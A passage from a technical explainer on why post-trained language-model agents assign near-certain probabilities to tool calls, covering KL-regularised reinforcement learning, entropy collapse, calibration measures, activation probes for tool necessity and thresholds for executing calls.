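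If every example contains a call, f = 1 and no finite log-odds are optimal, so the value depends on how long training lasted. The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds is p − f, so training raises the log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, which shrinks as the probability rises. In an idealised case where training can adjust the log-odds freely from an even split, reaching 0.9999 takes about 20 times as long as reaching 0.998. The difference between the two values in that case reflects only the length of training, not the question.

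### Saturation from small rewards

Reinforcement learning can produce near-certainty from a much weaker preference. A common objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero when they match. For a choice between a call with reward r_c and an answer with reward r_a, where the reference gives the call a probability of p_0, the objective is

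J(p) = p r_c + (1 − p) r_a − β [p ln(p / p_0) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p_0))]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(p_0 / (1 − p_0)) + (r_c − r_a) / β

The trained model's log-odds between two responses are the reference's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. For any number of responses, the optimal probability of each is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this with a Lagrange multiplier. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that the result is the Boltzmann distribution from physics. The temperature in that distribution corresponds to β.

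If the reference model gives the two options equal probability, a reward gap of 0.05 and a β of 0.01 produce log-odds of 5, or a probability of 0.993. The next table keeps the gap at 0.05 and varies the reference probabilities and β.

| β | Gap divided by β | Call probability, reference 0.5 | Call probability, reference 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
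| 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.94 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 |

The reward gap between searching and answering directly is small and the same in every row, yet halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers the chance of a direct answer from about 1 in 150 to about 1 in 22,000. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses that were equally likely before training makes the better one more than 10^43 times as probable as the other.

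In theory, the remainder never reaches zero while the penalty applies. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, so does the optimum. But a probability of 10^−43 is too small to matter in practice. A real network also can't represent every distribution, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with a small β, this limitation pushes training towards models that concentrate on a few valid outputs, even where the exact optimum would be more varied.

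### Which reward gap counts

At a decision point, the model hasn't finished its response, so the value of what can follow each token replaces the reward in the formula. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the token-level formula, in which the value of a partial response is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's continuations. Using the difference in accuracy between searching and answering instead of the difference in these values can be badly wrong.

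Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference is always right after a search and right 95% of the time when it answers directly. The average rewards differ by 0.05. But if the reference chooses each option half the time and β is 0.01, the formula gives a call probability of only 0.51, because training also improves the rest of the response. If the 5% of wrong answers come from unlucky draws, the trained model learns to avoid them after it has started a direct answer, so searching has hardly any advantage left.

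The figure of 0.993 is right when further training can't close the gap. This would be the case if the developer added a bonus of 0.05 to the reward for citing a source, or if the wrong answers came from questions where the model doesn't know the fact and can't tell that it doesn't, so it has to treat them like the other questions.

The Moon question may have no reward gap, because a grader that checks only the final answer scores both actions the same. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. In theory, this kind of training wouldn't make the agent search more often for the date of the Moon landing. If the call probability is still 0.998, earlier fine-tuning may have produced it, the reward may include a small bonus for searching, or training on questions where searching does help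 may have raised the probability here too.

### Training without a penalty

Some current methods drop the penalty. The formula above has no finite answer when β is zero, and the model's final behavior depends on the course of training. Ma and colleagues claim that, without a term that rewards entropy, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof shows only that such a model is optimal. Every mixture of correct responses is also optimal, because it too earns an average reward of 1, so the objective allows collapse but doesn't require it.

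Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path instead of the end point. They consider a model that picks among finished outcomes and improves its average reward by infinitely small steps. Each outcome's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average. For two outcomes with a reward gap of Δ, their equation simplifies to

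dL/dt = 2p(1 − p)Δ

so the log-odds of the better outcome keep rising for as long as the training lasts. They describe the growth of the ratio between the two probabilities as exponential. With two outcomes it is slower than that, because the factor 1 − p shrinks as the better option takes over, and in the long run the ratio grows only in proportion to time. As with imitation, it takes about 20 times as long to get from an even split to 0.9999 as to 0.998.

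They also argue that training makes common outcomes more likely relative to rarer ones with the same reward. This requires a third, worse outcome that lowers the average reward. Say the model searches and is right 50% of the time, answers directly and is right 30% of the time, and is wrong 20% of the time. Both correct outcomes have an advantage of 0.2, but the update multiplies it by 0.5 for searching and by 0.3 for answering directly, so searching becomes relatively more likely although it is no better. The effect weakens as wrong answers become rare. On a question as easy as the date of the Moon landing, it would be close to zero, unless the model learned to favour searching on harder questions and generalised from them.

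Training can also make an agent so likely to call a tool that it rarely tries answering directly, and the preference then tends to persist. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that, after reinforcement learning with tools, call Python or a search engine for sums as simple as 1 + 1. The paper attributes this to rewarding success in an environment where tools are always available, and it finds that with existing methods very few training attempts avoid tools completely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. If every response calls a tool, the group contains no direct answer to compare them with, so the scores can't reflect that a direct answer would have done as well. With 16 responses per group, every response calls a tool in 44%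 of groups when the call probability is 0.95, and in 97% when it is 0.998.

Their remedy requires at least 2 of the 16 attempts to use no tools, and reduces the reward for extra calls mainly on questions that the model usually gets right. Compared with GRPO, it lowered the average number of tool calls by 18% on two Qwen models and 25% on a Llama model, and average scores rose. The change was much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 90.2% of them with no tools. It made 1.08 calls per problem after GRPO and 1.01 after the new method. These are call counts, not probabilities, but an average of about one call per problem suggests that the model still habitually called tools on problems it could mostly solve without them.

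### Entropy and confidence during reinforcement learning

Researchers have measured how distributions sharpen during this kind of training, mostly on mathematics. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. The average entropy per token was apparently about 0.37 before training, judging by the threshold they set to match it. By the end of training it had fallen to 0.118 with one update per batch of responses, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four, a decline known as entropy collapse.

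The sharpening raised the probabilities of tokens in both correct and incorrect responses. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to the tokens of correct responses. Training narrowed this gap, so a high probability became a weaker sign of correctness. Adding a term that penalised entropy raised the probabilities further and narrowed the gap more, while a term that rewarded entropy reduced both effects.

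Ma and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with written reasoning switched off. Its average confidence on problems from a 2024 competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variation between responses shrank to about a sixth. Accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 42.5%, so most of the answers were still wrong. They define confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, but values this high seem implausible for a long solution and may be per-token averages. Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't avoid the problem. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that after such training, stated confidence clusters on a few values shared by correct and incorrect answers.

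Jin and colleagues trace the collapse in entropy to tokens with a positive advantage. A model mostly samples tokens that are already probable. When a response scores well, the update raises the probability of all its tokens and lowers that of the alternatives at each position, even where the token did not contribute to the success. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantage brought the final entropy down to 0.015, while training only on those with zero or negative advantage left it at 0.88. Because the same network produces every response, we can infer from this mechanism that its token probabilities will tend to be sharper in wrong responses too.

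The final level of certainty also depends on settings that have little to do with the task. GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so that rare tokens in successful responses could gain more probability, entropy ended at 0.54. Average accuracy on mathematics was 44.0%, compared with 45.0% for the GRPO run whose entropy ended at 0.018. Another run, which kept entropy near its original level, scored 45.4%. Models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ in entropy by a factor of 15 or more, and lower entropy alone is no reason to think a model is more capable.

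Reinforcement learning can also train a model without making it overconfident. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded them with the log-probability they had given to what happened, which is the cross-entropy score from above. They compared three common algorithms in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true rate. PPO and RLOO recovered the rates almost exactly, but GRPO drove its predictions to the lowest value available when the true rate was below one half and to the highest when it was above. The same happened when Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene experiments. GRPO divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group, and removing this step fixed the problem. The division makes the penalty for a surprising no count for too little once the predictions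 lean towards yes. The models in these experiments stated a probability as their answer, so the results don't show that the same change would correct an overconfident next-token probability for a tool call.

Collapse is also uneven across positions. Wang and colleagues followed a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model through reinforcement learning and found that training mainly changed high-entropy tokens. At the end of training, the fifth of positions with the highest entropy still overlapped by more than 86% with the original model's. If this holds for agents, a call token that was near-certain after fine-tuning will probably stay near-certain. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes collapse as frequent under several algorithms, but its method relies on the jumps in entropy that follow tool calls, so agents evidently remain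 uncertain at some positions.

For agents, the relation between entropy and success may depend on the harness, the program that manages the agent's tools and prompts. *AlphaDiana* (2026) ran Gemma-4-31B-IT on a set of visual questions with different harnesses. With OpenClaw, average entropy was highest in runs with a single tool call and lower in runs with more, and it was similar for correct and incorrect runs. With OpenCode, the entropy of incorrect runs peaked at about four calls, and from six calls on, correct runs had higher entropy than incorrect ones. Long, incorrect runs had low entropy under OpenCode, while under ZeroClaw, incorrect runs had higher entropy than correct ones. No single entropy threshold could therefore identify wrong answers under all three harnesses.

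### One number fits both processes

Both derivations depend only on outputs. The cross-entropy loss uses the probability the model gave the next token in the example, and the reinforcement learning objective uses the responses, their rewards and their probabilities. Neither depends on how the network computed those probabilities, so two networks that give the same probabilities on every training prompt get the same score, even if one follows a learned rule and the other deliberates.

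One invented agent has the rule "If the request is a factual question and there is a search tool, set the log-odds of a call to 6.2." Another weighs considerations. The chance to cite a source adds 4.0, the risk of misremembering the date adds 5.0, and the delay subtracts 2.8, which also comes to 6.2. Both give a call a probability of 0.998 for the Moon question. Ten decimal places wouldn't distinguish them, and neither would the rest of the distribution if they also agree on how to begin a direct answer. Their probabilities differ only when the prompt changes. If the user says that no source is necessary, the agent that weighs considerations drops to log-odds of 2.2, or a probability of 0.90, while the agent with the rule stays at 0.998.

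A less certain value wouldn't show whether the agent deliberated or followed a rule either. An agent that copied examples in which 60% of cases included a search would give 0.6 without weighing the options, and one that carefully compared two nearly equal options could also give 0.6. The probability would be evidence about the process only if deliberation produced such values more often, or less often, than rules do. Frequent examples, small reward gaps and a low β push the probability towards 0.998 whether the agent deliberates or follows a rule.

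## Checking whether a near-certain call is needed and correct

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days to which she gives an 80% chance of rain. Checking calibration requires specifying which event the probability refers to. For a tool call, there are at least three possible events: the model calls the tool, the model needs the tool, and the call as written is correct.

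A call probability matches how often the model makes the call almost by definition, because the software draws the token from that distribution. But it may be far from how often a call is needed or correct. In the Moon example, the call with the query "year of first Moon landing" is correct as written, but the model doesn't need it. An agent asked for this morning's exchange rate between pounds and yen does need to search, but its query may name dollars by mistake. The model chooses the call token before it writes the query, so the token's probability reflects such a mistake only to the extent that the prompt already makes it likely.

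A common summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts N predictions into bins by probability and compares each bin's mean probability, p_b, with the observed frequency of the event, f_b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |f_b − p_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in the bin. If a model gives 0.998 to a search on 1,000 prompts and needs the search on 400 of them, the error with respect to need is 0.598. A model that gave 0.4 to every one of those prompts would have an error of zero, yet its probabilities couldn't help anyone pick out the 400. Sorting ability needs a separate measure, usually the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen task where the model needs the tool gets a higher score than a randomly chosen task where it doesn't, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Only the order of the scores matters, so log-odds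 and probabilities give the same AUROC, provided that nobody has rounded the probabilities to 1.000 and created ties.

### Labelling need

To find out whether a model needs a tool, a developer has to run the task without it. *To Call or Not to Call* runs every task without the tool, with the tool required, and with the model free to choose. It defines need by the score without the tool, and utility as the score with the tool required minus the score without it. Tasks with a single right answer have four possible results.

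| Without the tool | With the tool | Effect of a call |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Costs time and money |
| Right | Wrong | Does harm |
| Wrong | Right | Helps |
| Wrong | Wrong | Costs time and money |

Needing a tool doesn't guarantee that a call will help, and an unnecessary call can make the answer worse as well as waste money. When GPT-OSS-120B described 500 entities from real chat logs without web search, 350 of its descriptions fell short on factual accuracy, and searching improved 44% of those. The other 150 were already good, and requiring a search made 32% of them worse.

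The free-choice run shows how well the model's own decisions exploit these differences. GPT-OSS-120B searched for 30% of the entities and scored 0.72, against 0.61 with no search, 0.76 with compulsory search, and 0.81 for a policy that picks the better result for each entity in hindsight. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 with its own choices and 0.94 with hindsight. Some of that gap is probably luck, because GPT-5.5 ran at temperature 1 and the better of two noisy scores is higher on average than either one. Among the open models, Llama3.2-3B searched for every entity and Mistral3.1-24B for none, so their choices don't indicate when a search is needed.

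The label also depends on how much reliability the developer demands. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, ran each question 10 times without a tool at a temperature of 0.7, and counted the tool as necessary if the model failed even once. A model that answers a question correctly with probability q passes all 10 runs with probability q^10, which is about 90% for q = 0.99 but only about 60% for q = 0.95. Raising the number of runs from 5 to 15 increased the average share of arithmetic problems labeled "necessary" from 26.2% to 34.7%. The label depends on the model too, since one model may fail a problem that another solves every time.

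To run the check, the developer collects a few hundred labeled tasks of varied difficulty, records the call probability for each in the free-choice set-up, sorts the tasks into bins by that probability, and plots the share of tasks in each bin where the model needed the tool. Bins of equal width in log-odds work better than bins of equal width in probability, which would put nearly every call into the top bin. As an invented example, suppose 300 tasks have a call probability above 0.99 and the model needed the tool on 120 of them. That is a rate of 40%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the call probability badly overstates how often the model needs the tool.

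If need does rise with the log-odds L, the developer can correct the scale by fitting

P(need) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aL + b)))

to the labelled tasks, and then testing the fit on others. If need doesn't vary with L, the fitted a will be close to zero and the formula will return the same average rate for every task. Rescaling can repair exaggerated probabilities, but it can't supply information that they lack.

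### When calibration arises

Some language models have well-calibrated answers even though nobody trained them to report their chance of being right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 responses to a question at temperature 1 and group those that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The model's confidence is the largest group's share of the responses. The model is calibrated if, among questions with 70% confidence, the largest group is right about 70% of the time.

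Their argument starts from the fact, derived earlier, that cross-entropy loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions with two possible answers but is right on only 60%. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces its average loss from about 0.696 to 0.673. Training that minimises the loss should find this easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version. They consider adjustments that raise or lower the probability of every response in the largest group by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, and show that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss.

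The rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that training finds every improvement the network can easily learn, which has been only partly proved. It also requires the network to estimate, before it writes anything, how its responses will divide into groups, because otherwise it couldn't tell which probabilities to adjust at the first token. To test this requirement, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 models of several sizes to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was usually well calibrated.

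The theory gives two reasons why an agent might lose its calibration. First, reinforcement learning maximises a reward instead of minimising cross-entropy, so a model can no longer easily improve its training objective by correcting its overconfidence. As derived earlier, a small reward gap can push probabilities close to 1. Second, the theory expects calibration when a model can predict its final answer, but a model that reasons in writing often can't do so until it has worked through the problem. These arguments remove the usual reason to expect calibration, but they don't prove that it must fail.

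More than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics largely agree with these predictions. Nearly all models without post-training, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and typically overconfident. In one family of Mistral models, the original and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When models without post-training reasoned in writing about mathematics, they also lost calibration, but they became underconfident instead of overconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, even though it made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

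These experiments cover answers to questions, not tool calls. The argument would still apply if responses were grouped into calls and direct answers, but the probability would be that the training example contained a call, not that the model needed one. Calls appear in the examples as often as the model needs them only if the people who built the examples put calls exactly where this model would fail without them. They could hardly have done so, because the model didn't exist yet. A model that imitates its examples perfectly may therefore give a probability of 0.998 to a search it doesn't need.

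### How often post-trained models call without need

Cheng and colleagues compared when a tool call was needed with when the model made one, using four post-trained models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Their choices disagreed with the labels for whether a call was needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the TruthfulQA questions. The more common type of error varied. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made a needless call on 38.2% of all problems and missed a needed one on 3.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B made a needless call on 15.0% and missed a needed one on 39.0%.

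The share of calls that were needed is a more useful figure for judging whether the model needed a call it made. The next table shows this share, along with the share of direct answers where a call was needed, both calculated from the counts that Cheng and colleagues give.

| Model | Arithmetic, after a call | Arithmetic, after a direct answer | TruthfulQA, after a call | TruthfulQA, after a direct answer |
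|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 7% | 39% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34% | 18% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 37% | 45% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47% | 54% | 36% | 25% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model was more likely to need the tool when it called it, but usually not by much. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, which was slightly less likely to need the calculator on the problems where it used it. All these calls came from greedy decoding, so the call token was the most probable token each time, yet the model needed the tool in only 22% to 56% of cases. A more lenient definition of need would lower these figures. These results come from small models on two kinds of task, so they don't establish how a current frontier model behaves, but they show that a model's preference for calling a tool can be a poor sign that it needs the tool.

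Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark for the same decision. When2Tool has 18 environments, each with its own tools and three levels of difficulty. Six environments test whether a calculation is small enough for the model to do unaided, six test whether it knows the relevant fact, and six test whether it can follow a procedure without making a mistake. There are 1,080 training tasks and 2,700 test tasks, and a program checks every answer. Tasks in fifteen of the environments need at most a simple lookup or calculation, while tasks in the other three need three steps in sequence. The Moon question is an easy task from an environment whose tool looks up the year of an event. The hard tasks in that environment ask about invented events, such as the signing of the "Accord of Velmorath", which no model can have seen in training.

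With a neutral prompt, the six models made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls on the 2,250 test tasks outside the chained environments. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on the 750 easy tasks, but it solves only 37% of easy tasks without tools, so it needed many of those calls. Llama-3.3-70B is better evidence of overuse, because it solves about 75% of easy tasks without tools and still made 1,482 calls on the same 750 tasks, or nearly two per task.

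Telling the models to call less often didn't fix the problem. Asking them to use tools "only if necessary" changed little. Warning them that tools were expensive reduced calls but removed useful ones too, even on easy tasks. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell by 17.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard tasks for each call saved per task. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped some Qwen models a little, but it led Llama-3.1-8B to announce calls without producing valid ones, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

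### Reading need from the activations

The models' activations may still contain information about whether a tool is needed, even when their calls don't reflect it. Sun and colleagues labelled each training task by whether the model solved it without tools, recorded every layer's activations at the last prompt token, and trained a linear probe to predict the label. On the test tasks outside the chained environments, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96.

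The breakdown by level rules out the simplest way the probe could be recognising only task difficulty, which is by telling the levels apart. Hard arithmetic tasks contain 12-digit numbers and hard history tasks contain made-up names, so a probe that detected only the level could perform well overall, but its AUROC within a single level would be 0.5.

| Model | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
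| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.831 | 0.904 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.906 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.941 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.939 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.849 | 0.956 |

A probe could still rank tasks well within a difficulty level by recognising only the type of task. The easy level, for example, includes both the median of five numbers and the MD5 hash of a common word, and a model is far more likely to get the median right. Sun and colleagues trained probes on three of the five simple environments in each category and got similar results when they tested them on all five, but that test included the three training environments. They also trained a probe on the difficulty levels alone. The necessity probe gave higher accuracy (84.8% against 82.2%) with slightly fewer calls at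 one threshold, but at others the two probes resulted in different numbers of calls and neither was clearly better. Sun and colleagues don't claim that the necessity probe is independent of surface difficulty.

Results on ordinary questions suggest that surface difficulty accounts for part of the result. When Sun and colleagues applied the When2Tool probe to six existing sets of factual questions without retraining it, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. Cheng and colleagues predicted much better whether a call was needed on arithmetic, where a long expression looks hard, than on TruthfulQA, where the wording reveals little about difficulty. A cleaner test would use two models and a set of questions that look equally obscure, where each model knows some answers that the other doesn't. A probe that detects a model's own knowledge should then predict that model's failures better than the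 other's.

### Acting on the probe

Sun and colleagues use their probe in a method called Probe&Prefill. The probe estimates the probability that the model needs a tool, and the software compares this estimate with a threshold to choose between a tool call and a direct answer. The software then writes the first sentence of the model's response, which announces that choice. The model writes the rest and can still do the opposite of what the first sentence announces.

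Averaged over the six models at a threshold of 0.5, the method cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. It removed 0.66 calls per easy task but only 0.24 per hard task, so the reduction was mostly where calls mattered least. The change in accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. On one of the six sets of factual questions, Qwen3-4B made 56% fewer searches with slightly higher accuracy, but on another it lost 2.8 points while making 6% fewer. Both Qwen3-4B results use the threshold that did best on each set's test questions, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

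In a side experiment with Qwen3-4B, they replaced the probe's estimate with other signals and kept the rest of the method the same. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% with the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether it could manage alone, and 85.6% with the call probability. The order was the same at about 0.6 calls per task. For this model, the call probability was the worst of the three guides to whether a call should be made, even though it determines whether one is made.

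Fine-tuning models to call tools only when needed didn't make their calls selective either. Sun and colleagues trained models on direct answers where the model had succeeded alone and on tool use where it had failed. If imitation matches the frequencies in the data, this should have tied the call probability to need. Qwen3-4B became more accurate, but its calls per task rose from 0.941 to 0.951, and to 0.998 after training on 6,000 examples. Training made only two passes over the data, which may be too few to approach the optimum, and the call token is only one of many that contribute to the loss.

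*To Call or Not to Call* trained probes on its models' activations to predict the need for a tool call and the call's utility. The probes for need were much more reliable, which is unsurprising because utility also depends on what the tool will return.

### The gap between need and action

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call the tool. The weights each probe applies to the model's activations define a direction in activation space. The two directions partly agreed at some intermediate positions, but they were close to perpendicular in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes its first output token. At the final layer of Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

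They call this a "knowing-doing gap", in which the model recognises that it needs a tool but fails to act on it. The angle alone is weak evidence for that, because two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give identical predictions. If two numbers in the activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first is perpendicular to a probe that reads only the second, yet both score every task the same.

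Tracking individual tasks gives better evidence. In most of the mismatches that Cheng and colleagues traced, the need probe's prediction was right but the model did the opposite. Many of these tasks had need estimates close to 0 or 1, so the mismatches weren't confined to borderline cases. The plot behind this finding shows a rescaled call probability, p(call) / (p(call) + p(best other token)), so its values differ from call probabilities over the full vocabulary. For example, in the earlier table where the call token had a probability of 0.45 and "Humans" had 0.20, the rescaled value would be 0.69.

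Even so, a probe is a classifier trained on the right answers. Its success shows that the activations contain information about need, but the rest of the network may be unable to use it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their result for the need probe is correlational.

Forcing or blocking calls according to the probe's prediction cut Qwen3-8B's mismatches on held-out arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%. But the model needed the calculator on only about 14% of problems, so blocking every call would have cut the mismatch rate to about 14% without any probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, which needed the calculator on about 41% of problems, the fall from 37.8% to 14.8% is much stronger evidence that the probe's information is useful.

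### Confidence after the tool has run

A needed and well-formed call can still lead to a wrong answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B to state its confidence in its final answer under three conditions: with no tool, with a tool it was prompted to use, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. They compared its average confidence on the questions it got wrong under all three.

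| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because search results are noisy and can seem to support a wrong answer, whereas code either gives a definite result or fails. That is plausible, but all the search questions were factual and all the code questions were mathematical, so the subject could account for some of the difference. The model was still overconfident when it used code, with a confidence of 0.87 in its wrong answers.

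Their remedy is a reward for stating confidence accurately. In one version, a correct answer with stated confidence q earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) and an incorrect one earns −β₂q². If the answer is right with probability π, the expected reward is highest at

q = πβ₁ / (πβ₁ + (1 − π)β₂)

which equals π only when the two weights are the same. With β₁ twice β₂, a model that is right half the time would do best to state 67%. Across the models they trained, rewards of this general kind reduced calibration error by up to 68% relative to the baselines.

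Token probabilities can mislead in the same way, because a near-certain call is not evidence that the run will succeed. The long OpenCode runs in *AlphaDiana* that ended in wrong answers had low entropy.

### When to execute a call

Some agents can hold back a call after the model has written it, for example to ask the user to confirm it. The right choice depends on c, the chance that the call is correct, and on the values of four outcomes.

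| | Call is correct | Call is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | A | B |
| Hold back | C | D |

Executing has the higher expected value when cA + (1 − c)B > cC + (1 − c)D. Provided that executing is better for a correct call and holding back is better for a wrong one, this rearranges to

c > (D − B) / [(D − B) + (A − C)]

The numerator is the loss avoided by holding back a wrong call, and A − C is the gain from executing a correct one. If a correct call is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1 and holding back is worth 0, the threshold is 1/2. If a wrong call is worth −9 instead, the threshold is 9/10. A search that does little harm when it fails might lose a ninth of what a good one gains, which gives a threshold of 0.1, while a call that deletes files would need a threshold close to 1.

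The call probability should not be used as c in this formula, because it is the chance that the model starts a call, not the chance that the call is correct. A value of 0.998 would pass any threshold up to the one for errors whose loss is 499 times the gain. But suppose only 60% of the calls with this probability are correct, and a correct call gains 1 while a wrong one loses 9. Executing them is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 per call on average, even though every call passes the threshold of 0.9. The call probability also changes with the temperature, which has no effect on whether a call that the model has already written is correct.

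The formula needs an estimate fitted to labelled calls. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) propose model-internal confidence estimators (MICE) in *MICE for CATs*. They decode a provisional output from each intermediate layer, measure how similar it is to the final call, and train a classifier to turn these similarities into a probability that the call is correct. With Llama 3 models on simulated tool-use tasks, the estimates were at least as well calibrated as the alternatives, and using them to decide which calls to execute gave better outcomes. An estimate like this should be fitted to calls the agent actually makes, and checked again whenever the model, prompt or tools change.

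### The check applied to the Moon question

A developer would first ask the Moon question many times with no tool available. Ten correct answers in a row rule out failure rates above about 26% at the 95% level, and it takes about 300 correct answers in a row to rule out rates above 1%. Suppose the model answers 1969 in all 300 runs, and again in 300 runs where it has to search first. Then the search has no measurable utility and the model doesn't need it, even though the call probability is 0.998. The call is still correct as written, so a filter that checks only for malformed or mistaken calls would let it through.

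Correctness alone is therefore the wrong test for this call. The fair comparison is between searching and answering directly, and searching is worthwhile only if

P(right with search) − P(right without search) > k

where k is the cost of a search as a fraction of the value of a right answer. For the Moon question the left side is about zero, so even a very cheap search isn't worth making. For the Accord of Velmorath, with a tool that has the date, the left side is close to 1. If the model gives a search 0.998 in both cases, its call probability can't tell them apart.

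To learn how the agent behaves in general, the developer would test several hundred questions with call probabilities near 0.998, including the Moon question, and count how many the model gets wrong without searching. The developer also has to label each answer right or wrong according to what users asked for. If they want a link to a source along with the year, a correct "1969" with no link counts as a failure, and the model needs the search.

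## Testing whether written reasoning makes the decision

The probability of a tool call, measured after the model has written its reasoning, is conditional on that reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning produced the choice or only justified it. To find out, a developer has to sample the reasoning many times, measure the probability before the reasoning is complete, and change the text to see whether the action changes too.

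### Averaging over traces

Let x be the prompt and r a trace, meaning the full text of one sampled run of reasoning. Before the model has written anything, the probability that it goes on to call the tool is

P(call | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) P(call | x, r)

where the sum runs over every trace the model could write. There are far too many to list, so in practice the developer samples some traces at temperature 1, reads the call probability at the end of each, and takes the average. (If the model sometimes writes text before it opens a call, the event probability after each trace should replace the call probability.)

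If ten traces for the Moon question split as in the earlier invented example, with seven ending at 0.999 and three at 0.001, their average is about 0.70. With only ten traces, the standard error is about 0.14, so a usable estimate needs a hundred or more traces.

Averaging the log-odds instead would give the wrong answer. They are 6.9 in seven traces and −6.9 in three, so their mean is about 2.8, which converts to a probability of 0.94.

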